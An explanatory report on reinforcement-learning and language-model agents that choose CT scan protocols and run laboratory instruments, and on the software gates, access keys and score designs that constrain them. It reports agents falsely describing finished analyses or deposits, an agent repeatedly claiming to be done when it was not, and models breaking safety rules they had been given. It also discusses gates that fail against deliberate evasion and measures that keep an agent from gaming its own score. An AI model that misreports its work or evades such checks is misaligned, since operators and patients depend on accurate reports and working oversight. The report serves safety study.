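Nobody can scan a person hundreds of times to find the best settings. In *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials*, Zou, Fenwick and colleagues (2026) therefore used a supercomputer to simulate CT images of 63 digital bodies, each with one to six liver lesions. The bodies had body mass indices from 15.5 (underweight) to 38.8 (obese).

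The policy could choose among 468 protocols. Each combined one of nine exposures (100, 120 or 140 kV with 25, 80 or 150 mAs) with one of 52 ways of turning the measurements into an image. The researchers trained the policy on 51 patients and kept 12 for testing. They simulated every protocol for those 12, so they knew which protocol scored best.

For a new patient, the system works as follows:

1. The scanner takes a localizer image, and two neural networks compress it to six numbers that describe the patient.
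2. The policy receives these six numbers, a code for the protocol it last selected, and the number of steps it has taken. It then selects a complete protocol, and does this for eight steps.
3. The software runs the policy 32 times, which yields about 15 different protocols on average.
4. A second model predicts how visible a liver lesion would be with each protocol. The software subtracts a penalty for dose and ranks the protocols.
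5. The system either uses the top-ranked protocol or first simulates up to eight of the leading ones on that patient and uses the best.

### How the score weighs dose against visibility

The score for a protocol is

J = d′/d′max − λ × (mAs − 25)/(150 − 25).

The *detectability index*, d′, measures how clearly a lesion stands out from the noise. Dividing it by d′max, the highest value among the training patients, gives a number that rarely exceeds 1. The last term, the dose penalty, is zero at 25 mAs and λ at 150 mAs. Nobody knows the size of a patient's lesions before the scan, so the researchers calculated d′ for the same hypothetical lesion in every patient, a sphere 4.2 mm across.

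The main results use λ = 0.18 and imply a d′max of about 10.8. For test patient 300, the best protocol at 150 mAs had a d′ of 6.62, so its score was 6.62/10.8 − 0.18 = 0.43. A protocol at 80 mAs had a d′ of 4.95 and a penalty of 0.18 × 55/125 = 0.08, so it scored lower, at 0.38.

The value of λ determines how much dose the patients get. When the researchers raised it from 0.14 to 0.20, the average mAs of the best protocols for the training patients fell from 127 to 95, and the average d′ fell from 4.05 to 3.59. Like the noise target on an ordinary scanner, λ is a single number set in advance that affects every patient. Zou and colleagues describe 0.18 as a balance between dose and image quality and do not present it as the clinically correct value.

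### How close the policy came to the best score

For each method, the researchers added up the scores of the protocols it chose for the 12 test patients and divided the sum by the total of the best achievable scores.

| How the protocol was chosen | Share of the best achievable score |
|---|---|
| At random | 31.0% |
| Policy without the localizer | 79.0% |
| One fixed protocol for everyone | 81.6% |
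| mAs from a rule based on body size | 82.6% |
| Best protocol for training patients of similar size | 84.4% |
| Policy with the localizer | 89.7% |
| Policy with the localizer and up to eight simulations | 98.2% |

The policy scored 10.7 percentage points higher with the localizer than without it (p = 0.021).

The policy's advantage over one fixed protocol (89.7% versus 81.6%) is much less certain. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), so the study does not show that a hospital would do better with the policy than with a well-chosen standard protocol. The rule based on body size, which imitates ordinary exposure control, also came within about seven percentage points of the policy.

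The policy's advantage over the fixed protocol became significant with two simulations of candidate protocols on the patient, and with eight the policy came close to the best score for all 12 patients. But each simulation needs a three-dimensional model of the body. The researchers already had one for each digital patient, whereas a hospital would have only a flat localizer image and perhaps an old scan.

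The policy did keep the system away from the worst protocols. Some of the 468 protocols had negative scores because the dose penalty exceeded the benefit to the image, and the worst scored −23.9% of the best score. The worst one the policy proposed scored 44.5%. A learned policy can narrow the range of settings in this way, but 12 patients are too few to establish a minimum score that a hospital could rely on.

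### Errors that cancel out in the average

Every protocol in the study was permitted, including those at 150 mAs. The version of the policy without the localizer had no information to tell the 12 patients apart, so it ranked the protocols in the same order for all of them and chose 150 mAs each time. The average exposure was 40% above that of the best protocols, and three patients received six times their best setting. A hard limit of 150 mAs would not have blocked any of these choices.

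The version with the localizer made errors in both directions. The table shows what it usually chose without simulations.

| Patient | Best mAs | d′ at best protocol | Policy's mAs | d′ at policy's protocol | Share of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 150 | 7.93 | 150 | 7.92 | 99.9% |
| 300 | 150 | 6.62 | 80 | 4.95 | 87.5% |
| 269 | 150 | 5.13 | 150 | 4.86 | 96.6% |
| 157 | 150 | 4.58 | 80 | 2.70 | 70.2% |
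| 141 | 150 | 4.46 | 80 | 3.17 | 92.0% |
| 279 | 150 | 4.34 | 150 | 4.34 | 100% |
| 200 | 150 | 3.73 | 80 | 1.85 | 55.8% |
| 252 | 80 | 3.34 | 80 | 3.29 | 99.0% |
| 143 | 80 | 2.87 | 80 | 2.86 | 98.8% |
| 154 | 25 | 1.52 | 80 | 2.07 | 80.1% |
| 167 | 25 | 1.40 | 80 | 2.18 | 93.7% |
| 163 | 25 | 0.88 | 80 | 1.37 | 58.4% |

Judged by the score, the policy gave too little radiation to four patients and too much to three. The shortfalls add up to 280 mAs and the excesses to 165 mAs, so they largely cancel. Over five training runs, the policy averaged 99 mAs, compared with 107 mAs for the best protocols. Someone who checked only the average would see a dose 8% lower and might consider it an improvement.

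An audit based on the median would also have difficulty because the hospital would not know that the median of the best protocols was 150 mAs. It would see that the policy's median, 80 mAs, compared well with doses at other hospitals, and could find the problem only by looking at the images.

Patients 157, 200 and 163 were the three largest and had the three lowest results, from 55.8% to 70.2%. The policy underexposed two of them and overexposed the third. Across all 12 patients, larger patients tended to have lower results (rank correlation −0.83). The six largest averaged 75.3%, compared with 97.0% for the six smallest.

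A hospital that compared image quality by patient size would notice the poor images of patients 157 and 200, even though the average dose looked normal. Comparing dose alone would be less useful, because the policy gave all three of the largest patients the same 80 mAs.

### A better score and a worse image

The errors above come from the policy, because a better search would have found protocols with higher scores. The score itself is also a problem, because the highest-scoring protocols give the minimum exposure, 25 mAs, to patients 154, 167 and 163, in whom the lesion is hardest to see.

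This happens because, under the formula, d′ must rise by about 0.86 to offset the 0.08 points lost by going from 25 to 80 mAs. In patient 163, d′ rises from 0.88 to 1.37, an improvement of more than half, but this adds only 0.05 points, so the lower dose scores higher. Extra radiation improves d′ by a roughly similar percentage in most patients, so the absolute gain is smallest where visibility is already poor.

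A standard conversion shows what these numbers mean for detection. Suppose an idealised observer sees two images and has to pick the one with the lesion. The proportion of correct answers is

Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing gives 50%. For patient 163, the observer would be right 73% of the time at 25 mAs and 83% at 80 mAs. For patient 300, the observer would be right more than 99.9% of the time at either 80 or 150 mAs.

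Under this score, patient 300 therefore gets an extra 70 mAs, which makes almost no difference, while patient 163 gets 55 mAs less, which might matter. Radiologists differ from the idealised observer because they have to search a whole liver for lesions of unknown size. But the comparison suggests that a score that rises linearly with d′ directs extra radiation to the wrong patients.

Improving the search can raise the score while making a lesion harder to see, and anyone monitoring only the score would record a success. After up to eight simulations, patient 163's share of the best score rose from 58.4% to 92.9%, while lesion detectability (d′) fell from 1.37 to an average of 0.82. Detectability fell because the search corrected what the study's measure counted as overexposure.

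Ordinary exposure control does the reverse and gives a large patient such as number 163 more radiation. A designer could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum d′ for everyone and penalising dose only once that minimum is met. If no permitted protocol reached the minimum, the system could refer the patient to a radiologist instead of taking a scan that might not show anything useful.

The score's dose penalty also depends on mAs but not on tube voltage. On a real scanner, going from 100 to 140 kV at the same mAs roughly doubles the radiation output, but the penalty would stay the same. The best protocols used 120 or 140 kV for all 12 patients and never 100 kV. The simulation also favored high voltage by keeping the lesion's contrast the same at every voltage, whereas in a real patient iodine stands out better at lower voltages.

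Zou and colleagues acknowledge that mAs is a rough substitute for dose and suggest measures that account for body size or individual organs. They also list other limits, including the small number of patients, the single diagnostic task and the lack of automatic current modulation. The study used only three mAs levels, so any error in exposure was at least a factor of 1.9. A scanner with finer steps would allow smaller errors. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often a policy would err in a hospital. The low exposures for patients with poor visibility are a firmer result, because they follow from the formula and would persist even with a perfect search.

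### Policies with a dose budget

In *Learning to Scan*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that controls the scan as it happens. The policy uses the measurements so far to choose the next angle for the X-ray tube and how much of the remaining dose to use there. If it chooses more dose than is left, the software reduces the dose to the remaining amount and ends the scan.

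This is a hard limit on the total dose. But the policy's reward depends only on how closely the reconstructed image matches the true one, so training favors using the full allowed dose, even for a small patient or an easy diagnosis.

Wang, Pelt and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Angle Selection and Dose Allocation in CT*, take a similar approach and add a reconstruction method that gives more weight to measurements taken at a higher dose. In their simulations, images improved most when the budget was small or allowed only a few angles. Their reward also measures only image quality. One version rewards contrast between a defect and its surroundings, which suits inspecting manufactured parts as well as medicine.

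A penalty like Zou and colleagues' would reward such a policy for stopping early, but a badly chosen λ can still lead to 150 mAs for many patients. A designer could use both a penalty and a budget, with the budget set in code that the policy cannot change.

These policies are further from clinical use than a policy that picks a protocol. Shen and colleagues noted that commercial scanners could not change angle and dose as freely as their policy required, because the tube would have to jump quickly between irregular positions.

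### A language model agent that edits scan protocols

A language model that edits the scan protocol itself can change settings that a fixed menu does not offer. *Scan-do Attitude* (Kang, Vorberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits protocol files for Siemens scanners. Each file consists of nested entries in XML, a text format for structured data. Separate entries describe the localizer (which Siemens calls a topogram), the main scan, and the images to reconstruct from the main scan.

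The agent handles a request in four stages:

1. A router splits the request into parts and sorts them into additions, modifications, deletions and others.
2. A planner finds the relevant entries, using a stored outline of the protocol. It writes a list of exact changes and an explanation in ordinary language.
3. The user reviews the proposal.
4. Another part of the agent makes the changes. To add something, it copies a similar entry and adapts it.

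The researchers tested the agent on an adult chest protocol with three language models, none specially trained for the task. They checked whether the scanner's software could read the edited file, and then whether the edit exactly matched the correct one. The results for GPT-4o, the best of the three, were as follows.

| Type of request | File readable | Edit exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Modify a setting | 89% | 67% |
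| Add an entry | 80% | 40% |
| Delete an entry | 75% | 25% |
| Structured request from other software | 80% | 60% |
| All requests | 83% | 52% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of only 23 requests, with 19 readable files and 12 correct edits. If so, at least seven files opened normally but did not contain the correct edit. The other two models did worse. GPT-4o-mini got 26% of the edits right, and Gemma 3, an open model that the researchers ran on their own computers, got 39% right.

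An exact match is a strict test, and some of the wrong edits may have been harmless. A leftover reconstruction, for example, wastes computing time but adds no radiation. The sample is also too small to give a reliable error rate.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old. Current models would probably make far fewer mistakes, but no newer test of an agent editing scanner files appears to have been published. Kang and colleagues trace some mistakes to missing information about the scanner, such as which values it supports and how one setting restricts another. Even a more capable model would need that information from the manufacturer.

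### Why a valid file can produce the wrong scan

Software that reads a protocol file checks that its entries are complete and in the right places, but it cannot check whether they match what the user wanted or what the patient needs. Suppose a radiologist asks for half the tube current in a follow-up chest scan, and the agent halves the current for the topogram instead of the main scan. The file still opens and every value is within range, but the patient receives almost the full dose.

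One of the published examples shows a similar confusion. A user asked GPT-4o-mini for a topogram from the side instead of the front. On a CT scanner, the table slides lengthwise for both views and the tube's position determines the view, but the agent changed the table's direction from "HeadToFeet" to "Lateral". It also entered the intended tube position, "Right", in a setting for the tube current.

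Human approval is supposed to catch such mistakes, but Kang and colleagues did not measure how often it would. The agent explained that it would make the topogram lateral by updating the table direction. A technologist who knew what the user wanted might well approve the change based on that explanation, because the error is in the device's technical settings. Reviewers can reliably catch such errors only if they can see what the scanner will do.

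An agent that adds a scan by copying and adapting an existing entry could also put a plain head scan's settings into a perfusion scan, the mistake that the FDA warned about after the brain perfusion overdoses. If it copied a CTDIvol of 50 mGy into a scan with 30 passes, the total of 1,500 mGy would trigger the usual CT dose alert.

A smaller error of this kind would produce no warning. Suppose the agent adds a second pass to an abdominal protocol by copying the first, at 10 mGy, when 3 mGy would be enough. The patient receives 20 mGy instead of 13 mGy. If somebody saves this as the hospital's standard protocol, every later patient scanned with it receives the extra 7 mGy.

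Ordinary code could catch many of these errors before a person approved the edit. It could list every entry that differs between the old and new files and calculate CTDIvol and DLP for both. If a user asked to remove an image reconstruction and the expected dose changed, the software could reject the edit. If a user asked for half the current and the dose barely moved, that would also suggest an error. These checks would not show whether halving the current was a good idea.

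Kang and colleagues want manufacturers to provide software interfaces with clear commands, so that an agent does not have to edit the raw file. With a command such as "set topogram view to lateral", the scanner's own software would work out the tube position, and a software gate could check a specific instruction.

### Choosing from a list of approved protocols

A hospital can reduce the risk of a malformed or unsafe edit by letting the model choose only from protocols that its staff have approved. A newer test, *Automated Chest CT Protocol Selection via Large Language Model Derived Text Embeddings* (Hosseini, Pouromidi and colleagues, 2026), used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to turn each request for chest CT into a set of numbers. A simpler statistical model, trained on 228,099 past requests at a large academic hospital, then used those numbers to choose among 18 protocols.

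The researchers compared the system's choices in 300 cases with the consensus of four radiologists. Its choices matched the consensus in 80% of cases, and the hospital's original choices matched it in 83%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.263).

The system did worse on rare protocols than its overall figure suggests. One of these protocols scans the chest early, to look for blood clots in the lungs, and again later, to show other tissue. The system chose it in 4 of the 12 cases that needed it, while the original choices were right in 9. For chest injuries, the system was right in 7 of 11 cases and the original choices in 10. These protocols made up less than 1% of past requests, so the model had few examples to learn from.

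Even when the system chooses the wrong protocol for a patient, it chooses an approved one. If it leaves out the later pass, the patient may have to return for another scan. If it orders two passes when one would do, the dose may nearly double. Dose limits on individual protocols would not catch either mistake, because each protocol is suitable for some patients.

The hospital's past choices also limit what the system can learn. The 300 cases included at least ten originally assigned to each of the 18 protocols. For two of these protocols, one for lung cancer that includes the abdomen and one for masses in the centre of the chest, all four radiologists rejected the original choice in every case. The model had learned from choices like these, and if it repeated them, a check against the hospital's records would count them as correct.

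## Language model agents that operate laboratory instruments

Language model agents already run instruments in several laboratories, where their commands move motors and switch on power supplies. Two systems from 2026 restrict their agents in different ways. At Duke University, an agent writes its own control code for an ion trap, and a software gate simulates each script before the trap runs it. At Zhejiang University in China, an agent writes recipes for a machine that coats X-ray mirrors, and its access key limits the kinds of command it can send.

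### An agent that writes code for an ion trap

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that wrote procedures for calibrating an ion trap at Duke. Most automated systems only adjust numbers in procedures that people have written. An ion trap uses electric fields to hold charged atoms in a vacuum, where physicists cool and control them with lasers. The Duke trap held one calcium ion and one molecular ion. Calibrating it before an experiment involves finding the laser frequency the ion responds to, cooling the ions' motion and measuring how long the calcium ion keeps a quantum state.

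The researchers assumed that the agent would not try to do harm but might reason badly or be misled by text in an error log. They connected it only to the gate, not to the trap.

### One script's path through the gate

Suppose the agent submits a script to scan a laser's frequency. The script goes through six steps:

1. **Syntax check.** The gate reads the script's structure without running it, and rejects it if it contains a forbidden instruction, such as one that would start another program on the control computer.
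2. **Simulated run.** A separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the instruments. It lists every operation the script would perform.
3. **Comparison with bounds.** The gate compares each frequency, amplitude, phase, voltage and switching pulse with the bounds an operator has set for that device. A single value outside its bounds blocks the whole script. If the simulation cannot reach a verdict, the gate blocks the script and refers it to a person.
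4. **Authorisation.** If every operation passes, the gate issues a token tied to the exact contents of that request. The token works once, and an edited script needs a new one.
5. **Execution.** The gate forwards the request to the control software, which runs the script on the trap and returns the data to the agent.
6. **Log.** The system records the decision and the run in a log that accepts additions but no changes.

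The gate decides without a language model, so the same script and bounds always produce the same result. To save time, it stores its approval of each script and doesn't simulate an identical one again. Approvals don't expire, so an operator who tightens a bound must also delete the old approvals, or a script that passed under the looser bound can still run.

The simulation follows only one path through a script. Some experiments measure the ion and use the result to choose the next operation. The simulated light detector always reports zero photons, so the simulator never reaches the commands for a bright ion. Simulating every path is impractical for long scripts, because a script with 20 yes-or-no measurements can have 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. The gate therefore rejects scripts in which it detects a branch that depends on a measurement. The calibrations in the study did not need such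 branches.

The gate approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in a control set. This matters because staff are tempted to loosen a safeguard that keeps blocking normal work. But the scripts covered routine tasks such as cooling and spectroscopy, and the gate would reject a sensible experiment that branched on a measurement. Adversarial tests by Wang and colleagues showed that the gate enforces its bounds on ordinary code but cannot be relied on to stop an agent that deliberately tries to evade it.

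### Hardware kept from the agent

Wang and colleagues gave the agent no control over two pieces of hardware. One is a doser that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The simulation shows commands to its valve and high-voltage line, but the gate rejects all of them. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. The researchers did not connect the agent to the oven because it runs from a bench power supply that the simulator does not cover.

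Other sensitive actions need a token from a person. One is switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases every ion, so somebody has to reload the trap. Instruments that the simulator does not model also need a token, which can allow a set number of uses. The agent used one such instrument, a waveform generator, to cancel magnetic noise. The simulated bounds check did not apply to it, so protection depended on the judgement of whoever issued the token.

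### Where the agent needed advice

The agent built the calibration in five stages and needed advice in only one of them. Its early results were noisy while it was learning to cool the ions' motion, so the operator told it to take more measurements at each point and set a standard for curve fits. The operator also asked for a faster sequence, and the agent rewrote the method, cutting the cooling time from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

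The agent needed much more help to cancel the magnetic field from the 60 Hz mains supply, which disturbs the ion. Without correction, the ion's signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds. The agent measured the noise and sent an opposing waveform to a coil. At first it adjusted only the waveform's overall strength and timing. The signal improved but then stopped improving, because the coil and amplifier shift each frequency in the noise by a different amount and no single delay can cancel them all.

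The agent kept refining the same two settings and repeatedly said it had finished. The operator told it to correct each frequency separately instead, specified which measurement to improve, and pointed out fitting errors that would have exaggerated the result. With the final waveform, the ion kept its quantum state for about 1,480 microseconds.

Afterwards the researchers asked the same model the physics problems as separate questions, and it answered them correctly. They concluded that the agent had the knowledge but became stuck in its first approach as the conversation grew. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single campaign, and the model could also infer from a well-posed question that there was something to reconsider. The gate could not have helped, because an adjustment can be within bounds and still achieve nothing.

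### Motor limits at a synchrotron

A gate can be much simpler when the agent sends single commands instead of programs. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago (a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays). The agent mainly analyses data but can also move motors. Before each move, code checks the target position, the switches at the ends of the motor's travel, the speed and the running time. It also blocks any single move longer than half the motor's range.

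The researchers tried 50 unsafe requests on each of four language models, using simulated motors. The checks let through no unsafe commands in 200 trials. When the rules appeared only in the model's instructions, 15 of the 200 trials (7.5%) produced an unsafe command, mostly an oversized move. The checks' success is unsurprising, since the researchers wrote them for the same kinds of request that they tested. The 15 failures are more informative, because they show that models sometimes broke safety rules they had been explicitly given.

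Each laboratory currently has to build its own gate of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification in which each device's driver, the software that translates commands for it, enforces safety limits. *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the company noze, describes a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers created six faults, including a missing sample plate and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved, which is an encouraging result from a small test.

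### A mirror-coating machine bounded by a key

In *sputtering*, ions from an electrically charged gas knock atoms off a solid source, and the atoms settle on a nearby surface as a thin film. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent use sputtering to make mirrors from 30 pairs of carbon and ruthenium layers. The thickness of one pair, called the *period*, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects at a given angle. The target period was 6.85 nanometres (nm), and such mirrors need it to be accurate to about 0.1 nm.

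The machine's control software offers agents 17 commands in three tiers. A Read key gives access to 12 commands that inspect the machine. A Recipe key adds four for checking, uploading, starting and aborting a recipe. A Manual key adds direct control of individual devices. The software checks the key at every call. The agent held a Recipe key, so it could not switch on a power supply directly, but it could write a recipe that did so.

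The machine's interlocks block the same actions whether they come from the operator's panel or the agent. But the interlocks that Penkov and colleagues describe run inside the control software, so a fault in that software could disable them along with the key check. The Therac-25 exposed this weakness. A separate controller runs the vacuum system, and the workstation can monitor the vacuum but not command it.

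| | Ion trap | Mirror-coating machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes | Python scripts | Recipes in the machine's own language |
| What the software checks | Every simulated operation, against bounds for each device | The key's tier, the recipe's form and the interlocks |
| When a person grants permission | At each sensitive action, or for a set number of uses | Once, when issuing the key |
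| Limits on process settings | Bounds in the gate's configuration | Partly written rules that the operator applies |
| What the agent cannot use | The gas doser and the oven | Direct device commands |

The mirror system is weaker in the fourth row. Its limits on layer thickness, running time and how fast the power may rise are laboratory policy, and the software does not enforce them.

### How the error fell from 20% to 0.79%

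The thickness of a layer is roughly the deposition rate multiplied by the time. The agent received rates calculated from the laboratory's old records. Each carbon layer had to be 5.38 nm thick, and the recorded rate was 0.0403 nm per second, so the agent set the time to 5.38/0.0403, or about 133 seconds.

The carbon was arriving about 30% faster than the records showed. The first mirror had a period of 8.25 nm, and a second from the same recipe had one of 8.19 nm. The errors were nearly identical, which suggested a wrong rate rather than random variation.

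People then measured the mirrors by *X-ray reflectivity*, in which the angles of the reflected peaks reveal the period. The agent received the results as numbers and fitted a new formula to them:

thickness = r × (t − t₀),

where r is the deposition rate, t is the time, and t₀ is a delay of 6.07 seconds before the layer starts to grow. With the agent's new carbon rate of 0.0552 nm per second, a 5.38 nm layer takes 6.07 + 5.38/0.0552, or about 103.5 seconds. The agent also lengthened the ruthenium time, because those layers had come out too thin.

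| Mirror | Carbon time | Ruthenium time | Period | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 133 s | 31 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
| Second, same recipe | 133 s | 31 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| After one correction | 103.5 s | 37.3 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
| After two corrections | 103.0 s | 43.3 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

The first correction clearly worked. The effect of the second is less certain. Three earlier mirrors made with identical timing differed by 1.7%, so chance alone could have reduced the error from 2.26% to 0.79%. However, the agent had lengthened the ruthenium time again, and the ruthenium layers thickened from about 1.29 to 1.41 nm, so the correction probably contributed.

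The study cannot show whether the agent did better than a technician, because Penkov and colleagues did not deposit the human-written recipe they had planned as a comparison. All four mirrors were also made with the same machine and the same pair of materials.

### Measurements the agent could not change

An agent that can edit or choose its own measurements can report a low error without making a good mirror. Penkov and colleagues prevented this by controlling access to the records. The agent's account in the laboratory's electronic notebook was limited to one project, and the server blocked requests for anything else. A person entered every measurement used for scoring. A separate language model session read the archive and passed the agent the numbers it needed. The agent had no web access or command line to get around these restrictions.

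The researchers also fixed the scoring rule before making any mirrors, so nobody could later pick whichever measure looked better. A mirror passed if its average period was within 3% of the target. Using the average affected the outcome, because the first pair of layers in the third mirror was 3.23% off and would have failed on its own.

This protection has had only limited testing. Nobody has deliberately tried to break it, and people still made judgements when fitting the X-ray curves. Penkov owns the company that sells both the control software and the notebook, a conflict of interest which the paper discloses. The paper also lists 16 defects found during the work, many of them in the company's products.

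Several other systems show that an agent's own report is not enough to establish what it did. Penkov's agent reported depositing part of a layer in a run that deposited nothing. At the synchrotron, Tripathi and colleagues found that models sometimes described a finished analysis, including file sizes, when no analysis had run. Their software now withholds any result that no executed command supports, which proves that a calculation ran but not that its answer is right.

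Checking an agent's answer takes a further measurement. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google agent that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. The agent once identified a molecule as an improvement, but an experiment with controls showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The agent then changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results.

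### Accepted commands that do nothing

Even an honest agent can misjudge what a machine is doing. The mirror-coating software replies as soon as it accepts a command, before the machine has acted, so the agent cannot tell from the reply alone whether the machine has carried out the command.

| What the agent receives | What may be true |
|---|---|
| "Accepted" | An interlock refused the action a moment later and recorded this only in the event log |
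| "Accepted", for a wrongly formatted power command | The software discarded the command and the supply is still off |
| A lost connection | The machine may already have carried out the command |
| An active alarm | The fault may be over, because the alarm stays on the list until an operator resets it |
| A reply to an abort command | The machine is still shutting down, which takes about 30 seconds |

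If the connection drops after an agent sends a command, sending it again can be worse than doing nothing. For example, if the first command toggled a valve open, a repeat closes it. The software connecting the agent to the machine therefore repeats only requests for information, and the agent has to check whether an action happened.

The shutdown takes 30 seconds, about as long as depositing one ruthenium layer. It can also stall if a recipe has opened a dialogue box, because the box stays open after the abort until a person dismisses it. Pausing after a fault is no safer, because a pause doesn't close any valves and the gas keeps flowing.

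Penkov and colleagues recommend checking the machine's state after every command, which works only if the reading is current. In the first run, the power supplies were delivering no voltage, but the agent was receiving an old reading and could not detect that the plasma was missing. A person at the machine noticed and ordered an abort. The researchers then required every recipe to include a check for the plasma before any material reached the mirror.

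An agent can also read the commands correctly and still misjudge what the instrument is doing. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents run a microscope that images atoms with a very sharp metal tip. When the motor that moves the tip jammed, an agent guessed that the tip had moved off the sample and ordered longer moves. Even after the operator explained the jam and raised the drive voltage, 6,000 commanded steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nm.

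The agent may also be offline when something fails. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes a camera system that watched fruit fly pupae and lost 51 hours of images after a video service stopped during unrelated work. The researchers added a regular message that confirms the camera is working and doesn't depend on the agent. If the message is missing, an alarm is raised. In a later 26-day run, the camera kept recording during the 11 days when the agent was logged out.

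### Permitted settings with poor results

Wang and colleagues designed their gate to protect hardware, and they say it does not check whether an experiment makes sense. A script could scan the wrong frequency range all night with every value in bounds. They expect the agent to find such errors from its results, but in the magnetic-noise experiment a person repeatedly had to find them.

The gate also does not catch combined effects unless an operator writes a bound for them. If two channels feed one laser beam and each is capped at 10 milliwatts, a script can set both to 10 and send 20 milliwatts through the beam. The gate also does not limit the total dose over many scripts, just as the legal limit on a fluoroscope's dose rate does not limit the total dose.

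In the mirror system, the recipe with the 20% error passed validation with no warnings. Another run completed every step on an empty holder, because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and the machine has no sensor for it. That recipe takes about an hour and a half of deposition. A thickness check on the same day revealed the mistake.

A third error persisted through all four mirrors. Each began with a ruthenium adhesion layer that was meant to be 19.7 nm thick but came out at about 13 nm, because the agent had used a deposition rate measured on layers of about 1.5 nm. The agent saw this result but judged it unreliable and kept the same deposition time. The main score was the period, which did not include this layer.

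Repeating a permitted action can also make a problem worse. In a trial of Anthropic's standard at the drug company Genentech, bubbles in a protein solution caused errors. According to noze, the agent tended to retry in the same well, which stirs the liquid and makes more bubbles. Researchers had to tell it to move to a clean well and mix less.

A gate can catch some poor choices if it has a model of the process. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, built one for a machine that carries thin material between rollers. A proposed change to the machine's controller must pass three tests in simulation:

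- The commands to the motors, and how quickly those commands change, stay within limits.
- Performance is better than with the current settings.
- The worst error remains acceptable if the simulation's assumptions are somewhat wrong.

The second test would reject a change that is safe but unhelpful, which the ion-trap gate would accept. But it combines tracking error, overshoot and settling time into a single number, so a change can pass by improving one of these measures while worsening another.

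It also needs an accurate simulation. Penkov found that the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the mirror machine's configuration file. The machine's simulator used the same file, so recipes that looked correct in simulation would have opened the wrong valve on the real machine. The safety software also relied on that file, so it could not have detected the error. Penkov corrected the labels before the agent made any mirrors.

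### Damage to equipment

No published report appears to describe an agent breaking a laboratory instrument. The closest documented case is temporary damage to a microscope tip in Cheng and colleagues' study. Operators reshape these tips with voltage pulses, but nobody can predict what a given pulse will do. One agent applied a one-millisecond, 5-volt pulse that turned the tip into a cluster with several points. An identical pulse then sharpened it, so a voltage limit could not have blocked the harmful pulse without also blocking the useful one. Cheng and colleagues do not attribute the jammed motor to the agent.

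The lack of reported damage is weak evidence of safety because few laboratories have used such agents for long, and the published accounts come mostly from the people who built them. The researchers also restricted the agents' access to risky controls. Wang's agent had no access to the oven, and Cheng's could not change the motor's drive voltage, so these studies do not show what an agent would do with either.

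## What the cases share: how harm arises inside permitted ranges

The Therac-25 killed patients by entering states its designers had meant to exclude. In most of the later cases, the machines did not exceed any limit. Fluoroscopes burned patients at legal dose rates, the CT scanners at Cedars-Sinai ran the protocol staff had stored, and a mirror recipe with a 20% error passed validation without a warning.

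Bugs and careless staff make harm within permitted ranges more likely, but it can occur without either. It can result from the score a controller maximises, the choice of which quantity to limit, or the number of people a setting affects.

### A limit that becomes the usual setting

Suppose a controller receives a score Q(D) for an image taken at dose D, and a hard limit L caps the dose. The slope of the score, Q′(D), is the gain from one more milligray. If the slope is positive all the way up to L, a higher dose always scores better, and the best permitted setting is

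D* = L.

If a controller's score rewards low noise, the score keeps improving as dose rises, because more dose means less noise. Under a limit of 20 mGy, the controller chooses 20 mGy. If staff raise the limit to 30 mGy so that large patients can have clearer images, the controller chooses 30 mGy for everyone. The staff probably expected few scans to approach the limit. A technologist might stop at 10 mGy because the image was good enough, but the controller goes to the limit because its score doesn't account for whether an image is already good enough.

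In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for policies with a limit on average cost. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the limit, then every best policy within the limit has an average cost equal to it.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that, under a budget of 10 mGy, the best permitted policy scored 0.70 at an average of 8 mGy. Without a budget, the best policy scores 0.90 at 18 mGy. Using the 18 mGy policy for a random 20% of patients would raise the average dose to 10 mGy and the score to 0.74, so the 8 mGy policy wasn't the best permitted one. The same argument shows that no policy that leaves part of the budget unused can be the best.

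Fan and colleagues built a training method around this result. When a policy's cost is below the budget, the method pushes the cost up towards it. On a simulated navigation task, it earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. Pushing the cost up makes sense if the budget was set at an acceptable level of harm. A CT dose limit isn't set that way, since hospitals have to make it high enough for their largest patients.

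Other methods also end up at the limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) describes software that chooses among ready-made controllers, for example to heat a building. In each round, the software applies the smallest penalty that brings the estimated cost down to the budget. The estimated cost therefore equals the budget whenever the budget restricts the choice, unless the penalty has reached its maximum.

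A score that stops rising once the image is adequate avoids this. Every dose that produces an adequate image then gets the same score, so even a tiny penalty on dose selects the lowest of them.

### A price on dose

A designer can also subtract a penalty for every milligray:

J(D) = Q(D) − λD.

The number λ acts as a price. Raising the dose improves the total score J as long as the next milligray adds more than λ to the image score. If each milligray adds less than the one before, the best dose is the one at which

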